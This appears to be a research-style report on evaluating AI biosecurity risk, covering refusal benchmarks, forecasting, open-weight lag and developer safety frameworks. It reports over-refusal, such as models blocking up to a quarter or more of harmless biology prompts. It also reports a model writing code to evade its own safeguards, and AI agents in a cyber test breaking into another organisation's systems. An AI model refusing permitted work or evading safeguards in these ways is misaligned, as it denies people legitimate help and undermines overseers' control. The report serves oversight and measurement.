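| Catastrophe Avoidance: the narrow, highest-risk topics | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted biosecurity testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern: risky topics with legitimate uses | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology: harmless questions, including some close to risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

A model serving an ordinary user should therefore refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, giving each model every prompt ten times. Refusal rates for risky prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

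They then retested four leading models in July 2026, only weeks after the first test:

| Model | Risky prompts refused, May | Risky prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The three large changes are too big to be chance. Gemini's refusals in May all came from the model itself, while nearly all those in July came from a filter around it, so Google had probably added or tightened that filter. The declines for GPT-5.5 and Grok matter more for safety, because anyone relying on the May results would have overestimated those safeguards. In the autumn, SecureBio found another decline, with Grok 4.7's refusals falling from 88.5% to about 80% in a month.

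One high-risk topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, accounted for more than 40% of the mistakes that each of the four most cautious models made in these tests. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt about it. Developers can fix a gap like this once they know about it, which is a good reason to keep testing after release.

BioTIER records whether a model provides what the user asked for, but not whether the answer is correct. A permissive model that knows little biology may therefore be less dangerous than a cautious, more knowledgeable one that occasionally provides harmful help. The prompts are also direct, single questions, so a high score does not show that a model would resist attempts to trick it.

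### The cost of blocking scientists

A model that refused every biology question would get a perfect score on BioTIER's risky prompts but be useless to a doctor, a student or a vaccine developer. BioTIER therefore also measures how often models answer 144 harmless prompts. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best at refusing risky prompts, answered only 76.3%, refusing about 34.

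Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was much stricter. The share of harmless prompts it answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November, apparently after Anthropic adjusted its filters. SecureBio found that it still refused nearly all the risky prompts, so the earlier strictness had blocked a good deal of harmless biology for almost no measurable gain in safety. These figures probably overstate how often a model would refuse an ordinary biologist, though, because SecureBio deliberately included many harmless questions close to dangerous topics.

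Another benchmark, *RefusalBench*, suggests that models can refuse dangerous requests without blocking so much legitimate work. Among nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. But Grok 4.20 did much worse on BioTIER's risky prompts, so it may refuse obviously dangerous requests but not subtler ones. The trade-off between refusing dangerous requests and allowing legitimate work is probably harder to avoid when a question is ambiguous.

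Excessive refusals can also weaken security. A scientist who keeps getting blocked may switch to a model with fewer safeguards, and the first reseller in Anthropic's report automated that switch for its customers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives told staff that models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. The concern is legitimate but also serves the company's commercial interests, so it helps to have outsiders measure both how often models refuse legitimate requests and how often they answer dangerous ones.

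Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot solve the problem and that companies should offer their most capable biology models only to vetted users. Vetting would help legitimate scientists and keep out most novices. It would do less to stop state programmes, whose scientists may have real credentials and respectable employers, as Biopreparat's researchers would have had.

### What monitoring misses

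Published cases are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and it does not say how many biology users it has or how many it investigated. Outsiders also don't know what share of misuse the company detects. If a developer finds 20 cases, the total is about 40 if it detects 50% of misuse, but about 1,000 if it detects 2%. Developers could estimate their detection rate by having staff secretly pose as malicious users and counting how many the monitoring catches.

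Detection also depends on what a company looks for and what it stores. Anthropic's classifier mostly did not flag the toxin projects because the company had built it to stop novices from making known weapons. The first reseller reached Claude through a service with *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not keep customers' conversations. Businesses have good reasons to want this privacy, but it leaves investigators very little to examine.

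Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's account supports policies the company favours, including user vetting and data retention, and Anthropic describes the classifiers as robust in the areas they cover. But it also admits that a banned operator returned within days and that Claude wrote code for avoiding its own safeguards. Those admissions make the account more credible, though outsiders still cannot check the underlying conversations.

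Open-weight models leave the largest gap in companies' records of misuse. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer can't see their conversations and has no account to ban. The best open-weight model in Marshall and colleagues' tests refused only 47.1% of the risky prompts, and users can remove those refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones. Someone who plans carefully and fears discovery has an obvious reason to use an open-weight model, so the most serious misuse may be the least likely to appear in a company's records.

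Even when monitoring works, it detects a dangerous capability only after the public has had access to it, and outsiders may not hear about it until much later. The Wall Street Journal published its findings about ChatGPT roughly a year after the conversations took place, and developers had released several newer models by then.

Anthropic could identify more than 20 organisations that one suspected Russian espionage group had targeted, but in biology the records usually end when the user moves on to laboratory work. A ban prevents further questions, but the user still has the earlier answers. If the user succeeds, the next sign anyone else sees may be an outbreak.

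## Trend lines and forecasts

Forecasters try to predict when a new capability will arrive before anyone can test for it, because records of misuse come too late to help anyone prepare. They can extrapolate from past test scores, predict from an earlier signal such as the computing power used in training, or ask experts.

### Extending past scores

The simplest forecast extends a line through past scores, and the result depends heavily on where the line starts. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in October 2024 and o3 scored 43.8% about six months later. Extending that line by a year gives about 64% for April 2026, but GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%. The flatter line from o3 to GPT-5.5 gives about 57% for November 2026, fairly close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%.

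A trend line also assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of general capability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dates the change to April 2024, around when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. A trend-line forecast made just before then would have been too low.

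Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for changes in the pace of AI progress by fitting several curves to past results and comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This method guards against choosing whichever curve looks best, but it detects a change of pace only after it has happened.

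### The dispute over sudden jumps

Trend lines would be of little use if dangerous abilities appeared without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

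Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the same progress looked smooth.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and each generation of models is ten percentage points more accurate at every step than the previous generation. A model gets a mark only if all ten steps are right, and errors are independent.

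| Generation | Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 68% | 2% |
| 4 | 78% | 8% |
| 5 | 88% | 28% |
| 6 | 98% | 82% |

A tester who ran the task 20 times on each generation would probably see no successes in the first three. The last two would then seem to have gained the ability suddenly, even though the underlying skill had improved at a constant rate.

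Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is more reassuring for forecasters than for everyone else, because if one serious mistake ruins a weapons project, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and the chance of success can rise sharply. Their work suggests looking for warnings in measures of partial progress, such as Anthropic's counts of critical failures and Active Site's records of intermediate steps. Both can show improvement while almost nobody is completing the whole task.

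The dispute has since shifted from whether jumps are real toward what people are measuring. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. A five-point gain near the bottom of a test may represent much more or much less improvement than five points near the top, so the same model can look like a leap on one measure and a small step on another. Changing the scoring therefore can't settle how large an improvement really was. But Epoch AI's results suggest that progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to scoring, such as a new training method.

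### General capability indexes

Forecasters can combine many tests instead of relying on one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes how to place models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. If models A and B were both tested on an old benchmark, and B and C on a newer one, B's results link the two benchmarks. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as RAND's analysis does for individual biology questions.

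A general index is useful for biology only if biology keeps pace with other subjects. In December 2025, SecureBio's Cai said that trends in other fields seemed to line up with those in biology, so anyone with a view on where AI is heading could probably apply it to biology too. Cai was describing broad trends, and a general index wouldn't show differences within biology, such as GPT-6.2 Astra doing better on questions about human pathogens but worse on molecular biology.

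Single models can also score well above the trend. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the company's own index, but it placed Claude Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that trend line. At the earlier pace, Anthropic would have reached that score about five months later. A five-month forecasting error is large when there may be no more than five months to prepare.

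### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Developers plan it before training starts, which makes it about the earliest signal available, and some laws use it as a cut-off. It also has a well-established link to one measure of performance, called *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A common formula is

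loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^*α*

where *C* is training compute and *E* is a floor that more compute cannot remove. Researchers estimate *E*, *A* and *α* from smaller training runs. If *α* is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. Researchers can forecast loss quite reliably in this way, but they have had less success predicting particular skills.

Anthropic's recent models show that training compute can be a weak signal of capability. In December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. The total includes the later stages of training, according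 to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Because the disclosure covers only most of the models, Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more.

Estimates in Epoch AI's data on general capability point the same way:

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | General capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
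| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

By these figures, Grok 4 used more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 but scored about the same. GPT-4 used over three times as much as Kimi K2.5 and scored far lower. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even if they are far off, compute and capability would not match closely.

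Better algorithms explain much of the mismatch over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations to reach would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A fixed compute cut-off would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year.

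Compute also doesn't measure what a model has learned. The extra training that turned GPT-5.5 into GPT-Rosalind-5.5 probably added little to the total compute, but it focused on the life sciences, the subject of concern here.

#### Loss as an alternative signal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use loss to help set limits on progress. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms as well as compute, so it should be a better signal than compute alone.

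But the trend in pretraining loss changed recently. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. General capability did not accelerate nearly as much, and Radar Digital reports that researchers disagree about why. OpenAI measured this loss on its own computer code, so it is an especially indirect guide to biology.

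Capability can also rise while loss barely changes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that developers measure loss after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's o3 outscored GPT-4.5 by 12 points despite a worse loss. Forecasts based only on loss would have missed these gains, so developers need to test models again during and after reinforcement learning, when many of the relevant skills may appear.

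### Asking experts

Experts can consider factors that trend lines leave out, such as whether a malicious group could obtain a laboratory. The largest survey of such expert forecasts is a 2025 study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how 13 possible AI capabilities would change that probability.

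The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. Assuming AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the median estimate rose to 1.5%. If those rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% in the first case and 14% in the second.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests that the institute ran with SecureBio showed that o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts' forecasts for a test in their own field were at least five years too late. By April 2025, AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

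Experts gave the 1.5% annual risk for a hypothetical future, and people do not always change their minds as much as they predict, so their current estimate may be lower. In a follow-up, Parry and colleagues began surveying 77 experts and superforecasters after o3 had passed the VCT milestone, and the median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies asked different people, some of whom may not have known about o3's result.

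Estimates also varied widely around the median. In the follow-up, a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

Parry and colleagues then told participants the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which AI had helped novices much less than most of them expected. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was sensible, given that the trial tested novices but not trained scientists. It was small, as the participants still thought that other factors mattered more.

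The forecasters would have reacted more strongly to a worrying result. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. They thought such results were unlikely for now, and predicted that 11% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2030 trial.

Forecasters in these two studies expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on an exam, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to ask forecasters separately about exam scores and practical success, and to distrust any forecast that derives one directly from the other.

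### From test results to a risk estimate

An overall probability doesn't show where experts disagree. A 2025 report by Luca Righetti for GovAI, a nonprofit research organisation, breaks the problem into parts. It covers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. It excludes state programmes and non-contagious weapons such as anthrax.

The model has six inputs:

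- how many people there are at each level of scientific training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- how many of those would still fail or be stopped for other reasons
- what share of the remainder would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

The first five inputs give an annual probability, and the sixth turns it into expected deaths. Righetti estimated each input from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a survey of forecasters.

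Righetti then asked what would change if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is met if, in a controlled trial, AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is met if AI gives help with attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory.

| Estimate | Annual probability without these capabilities | Annual probability with them |
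|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Eleven reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The brackets show 90% ranges. Righetti's central estimate corresponds to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year if nobody adds further safeguards. This is an average over many possible years, most with no such epidemic and a few with far more deaths.

The ranges are wide partly because the model multiplies uncertain numbers. If three inputs could each be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. Intent is probably the hardest input to estimate, since very few people have attempted such an attack, and no test of an AI system can show how many more would try. The reviewers' medians were similar, which is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers were assessing Righetti's model and may have been influenced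 by its figures.

The model is most useful for showing which evidence would change the answer. Active Site's trial is directly relevant to the laboratory threshold. It largely ruled out a ten-point gain from AI, even on tasks simpler than making influenza. AI models from mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of the threshold, at least for beginners like the trial's participants.

### How far open-weight models trail

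Restricting access to a closed model loses much of its value once an open-weight model can do the same things. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as advance notice of open-weight capabilities.

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
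| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models in cyber capability through most of 2025, so the warning time has since shrunk. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on our new* reported that the gap had broadly held since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November, performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a slightly longer October estimate.

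These estimates concern general or cyber capability, so applying them to biology assumes that open-weight developers catch up at a similar rate there. The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may train towards public tests, or their training data may contain the answers, and either would make open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they are. Private biology tests would therefore give a better estimate of the gap.

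Measuring the gap between open-weight and closed models in months avoids part of Lewis's objection to capability scales. A tester can tell whether an open-weight model has matched a closed model from June by checking which one scores higher, without knowing how much capability a point represents.

How long governments and companies have to prepare for a dangerous capability depends on how early testers find it. Suppose open-weight models trail closed models by five months. If testers find the capability two weeks before a closed model's release, governments and companies have about five and a half months to prepare before open-weight models have it too. If the evidence comes from a year-long laboratory trial that begins on release day, open-weight models will have had the capability for seven months by the time the results arrive.

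Some precautions also stop working once open-weight models close the gap with leading closed models. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the annual epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They put it at 0.4% if leading models also had to stay closed and have safeguards against users who try to trick them, and major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. An open-weight model with the same capability would defeat the restrictions on models but not the screening. Screening laws usually take much longer than five months to pass, so governments would have to start work on them based on a forecast to have them in time.

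## Deciding and reporting in time

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set *capability thresholds* in advance. These are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold is most useful while the developer can still change the model, delay its release or limit who can use it.

### Current thresholds in biology and chemistry

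OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches one of them, High, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and compares the model's help with the help available from 2021 tools, before ChatGPT existed.

A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level.

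OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a single rating, based mainly on biological tests because biological threats could do more harm. A High rating in "biology and chemistry" therefore mostly reflects a model's capability in biology, and the tests could miss a model that is unusually capable in chemistry.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. A model reaches its lower threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A higher threshold covers novel weapons. Anthropic revised this threshold's definition in May 2026 to better match the threat it is meant to address.

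Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the Critical Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm. The company adopted this definition in September 2025. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, and it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve a *safety case*, an argument that severe risks are acceptably low, before any general release.

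The companies have a lot of discretion in interpreting words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe". Amazon's framework, by contrast, set a numerical standard for material uplift. OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for individual tests, but it calls them indicative and uses them only to inform an overall judgement.

Company insiders make that judgement. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the results and recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's April update, describes the new tracked levels as an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. This criticism largely applies to OpenAI's framework too.

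The companies also differ over what they would do if a competitor were careless. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic will keep at least its current ASL-3 protections on models that reach its biological and chemical thresholds, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. These conditions should prevent a sudden collapse in standards but may not prevent a gradual decline, because each new competitor with weaker safeguards could justify another small reduction.

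### Two decisions without proof

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had never applied to a model before. These included classifiers and stronger security against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic had no proof that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon, but could no longer rule it out.

OpenAI made a similar decision eight weeks later. In June 2025 it had announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, and treated it as having reached that threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same for GPT-5 in August, with the same caveat.

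Both companies had reversed the usual burden of proof, so staff needed evidence that a model was safe before leaving safeguards off, rather than evidence of danger before adding them. The change suited the evidence available in 2025, when models had passed the exams that were once a source of reassurance and nobody had results from a large laboratory trial.

In hindsight, the decisions may have been false alarms about novices, because Active Site's trial found that that summer's models gave them no clear benefit. But the trial was too small to settle the question, and its results came out months after both releases. A company that waited for them would have left its models with weaker protection in the meantime.

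### False alarms and misses

A company that decides before it has proof of whether a model is dangerous may needlessly inconvenience biologists with safeguards on a harmless model, or fail to act on a dangerous one that someone could then use to cause harm.

Suppose *p* is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *M* is the expected harm if it has and nobody adds safeguards, *e* is the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile when

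*p* × *e* × *M* > *C*

If *M* is 50 times *C* and the safeguards prevent all the harm, the company should act once *p* exceeds 2%. If they prevent only half the harm, the threshold is 4%. Either way, the company should act long before it is confident that the model is dangerous.

*M* and *C* are hard to choose. Righetti's central estimate is about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year if AI has crossed the thresholds in that model, so a 10% chance that it has would correspond to 1,200. That seems to justify considerable inconvenience, but the estimate is extremely uncertain. Blocking questions also harms people if it delays a vaccine or a drug, and nobody has measured that harm.

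The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily a company can correct them. It can loosen a filter that turns out to be too strict, as Anthropic apparently did for Claude Opus 5.5, but it cannot take back an open-weight model it has released or dangerous advice that somebody has already received. This makes precaution more attractive when a release is irreversible.

Rating a model Critical as a precaution is a harder decision than rating it High. A mistaken High rating mostly leads to unnecessary filters, while a mistaken Critical rating could stop development of a company's most valuable product. Executives will therefore probably want stronger evidence for a Critical rating. In biology, that evidence will also be harder to get, because the relevant capability is helping an expert create something new.

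Repeated false alarms also make ratings less informative. If a developer rates every new model High as a precaution, outsiders can no longer tell from the rating whether anything has changed. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing their confidence along with the level. Similar safeguards are justified whether a developer has shown that a model has a dangerous capability or just cannot rule it out, but the difference matters to a health agency deciding how urgently to prepare.

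### The ratings of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's wording on biology has become firmer since 2025. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, still said the company was "treating" its models as High. In November, OpenAI "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol met the High threshold, according to a passage of the GPT-6.2 system card quoted by Mowshowitz. This reads like a finding rather than a precaution. But no public trial has shown a novice making a real threat with either model, so the finding presumably rests on exams, agent tasks and expert judgement.

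| Category | Rating of GPT-6.2 Astra | What the framework requires | When OpenAI first used the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security | July 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Safeguards during development as well as before release | September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra |
| AI self-improvement | High | Stronger security | November 2026, for a released model |

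The biology rating prompted little new work because OpenAI had been building and reusing safeguards for High models for 16 months. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards can be reused, and most releases are expected to need few new ones. An outside test of refusals led to the most important change for biology before the November release, and that change would have been needed at any rating.

The High category has become very broad. It includes ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI classified as High without definitive evidence, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores far above specialist virologists in their own field. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework how far a model has moved beyond the High threshold unless it reaches Critical. An intermediate level would help, and could require a specific step such as a new laboratory trial or tighter limits on access.

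The Critical rating in cybersecurity meant that, even before release, OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by GPT-6.2 Astra itself. The system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes the safeguards as OpenAI's strongest yet. It also says that OpenAI changed how readily the models refuse high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to trick.

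Only the self-improvement rating was new. A model reaches High in this category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable, mid-career research engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported. OpenAI responded to the High rating with closer monitoring and more checks on the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz credited the company with admitting the rating instead of avoiding it, but did not expect these steps to be enough in the situations where they would matter most.

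This rating matters for biology too, because if AI speeds up the development of its successors, biologists will have less time to test each model before the next one arrives.

### Cybersecurity as a comparison

A developer can decide quickly when testers can check a finding directly, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating. In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed a large improvement in the unreleased model's hacking ability. OpenAI concluded one evening that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day, 7 August. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, monitored the remaining work for risky actions and arranged tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

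Like the 2025 decisions in biology, this was a precaution, but this time testers confirmed the capability within weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. All were in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer itself.

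A tester can check such a result by running the attack on an isolated computer and seeing whether the command runs. Anyone with the same software can repeat the check. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, 25 days after its first warning.

The company used some of that time to strengthen the model's safeguards. When testers tried to trick GPT-6 Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. It also warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that had nothing to do with security. (A two-week pause in some training had a different cause. It followed an incident in which AI agents taking a cyber test broke into another organisation's systems.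 GPT-6 Astra was not involved.)

No equivalent demonstration is available for the Critical level in biology, because proving that a model can help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen would require creating one. Even a harmless substitute takes a lot of laboratory work, as the nearly 300 AI-designed bacterial viruses showed. If OpenAI waited for evidence as strong as it had in cybersecurity, it would have to cause the danger that the rating is meant to prevent before it could rate a model Critical in biology.

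OpenAI reported the new software flaws to the software's maintainers, who can fix them for everyone. Developing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer, so a warning about biology needs to come earlier than one about software, even though the evidence usually comes later.

The contrast with cybersecurity has limits, because testers can check some biological work by running code, such as a rebuilt prediction tool. Judging real-world harm in cybersecurity also takes a lot of inference, since a working attack on a browser in a test does not show how much damage criminals would do with it.

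### Which evidence arrives in time

| Case | Period measured | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Outside biology assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra | First access to first findings | 4 |
| The same assessment | First access to public release | 22 |
| Cyber rating of GPT-6 Astra | First public warning to confirmed rating | 25 |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | Start of trial to publication | 237 |

The first two figures follow from the dates SecureBio published. They show that benchmarks and short expert conversations can affect a release, as they did here. The laboratory trial took more than ten times as long as the period between SecureBio's first access and the release.

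The comparison is slightly unfair to laboratory work, because the 237 days include analysis and writing. Active Site could have told developers its main result privately before publishing it. But the laboratory work alone took 56 days, about two and a half times the 22 available, so faster writing would not have made the results ready in time for the release.

Desk trials fall in between. In Anthropic's trial, biologists wrote their protocols within three days, so a company could complete a similar trial within three weeks if it had already recruited the participants, prepared the control group and booked the graders. Zhang and colleagues' trial of written exams, which lasted two months, would have taken too long.

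OpenAI's framework divides its tests in a similar way. *Scalable evaluations* are automated tests run on every model the framework covers. *Deep dives* are slower studies, including expert probing and laboratory trials, that check whether the automated tests measure the right thing. If a model stays below the automated tests' indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may decide against a deep dive. This is practical when new models arrive every few months, but the decision then depends heavily on whether those thresholds are correct.

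A slow laboratory trial can still improve a fast decision about a new model if researchers decide in advance how to interpret the model's test scores. They could run the automated tests on the same models that novices used in the trial, then state how much higher a new model would have to score before the trial's results stopped being reassuring. Since the models used in Active Site's trial, the best score on the Virology Capabilities Test has risen from about 44% to 61%, and nobody had agreed beforehand whether a gain that large should trigger a new trial.

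OpenAI also treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods. A sensible company would therefore leave a margin below its threshold and make the margin larger when testers have had less time.

Developers can also match the breadth of a release to the evidence they have. A release limited to vetted users reaches fewer people and is easier to reverse than a public one, so a week or two of testing may be enough. The company can then widen access as results from slower tests arrive. Open-weight developers have the most reason to wait for a laboratory trial because they cannot recall a model after releasing it. They could first offer the model through their own service, run the trial meanwhile, and publish the weights only if the results were acceptable.

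### Who must be told, and how fast

A company that discovers a dangerous capability may be the only organisation that knows about it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This lets one developer warn another before either publishes anything. But the agreement is voluntary and covers only members, which leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, who make many of the leading open-weight models.

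Governments have started to impose duties of their own.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and enforcement powers in August 2026 | Safety report to the EU's AI Office by release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public report by release; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
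| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with duties due to begin on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | None in law |

The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and signing the code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. A signatory assesses its most capable models for severe risks, including chemical and biological ones, and gives the AI Office a report on each model.

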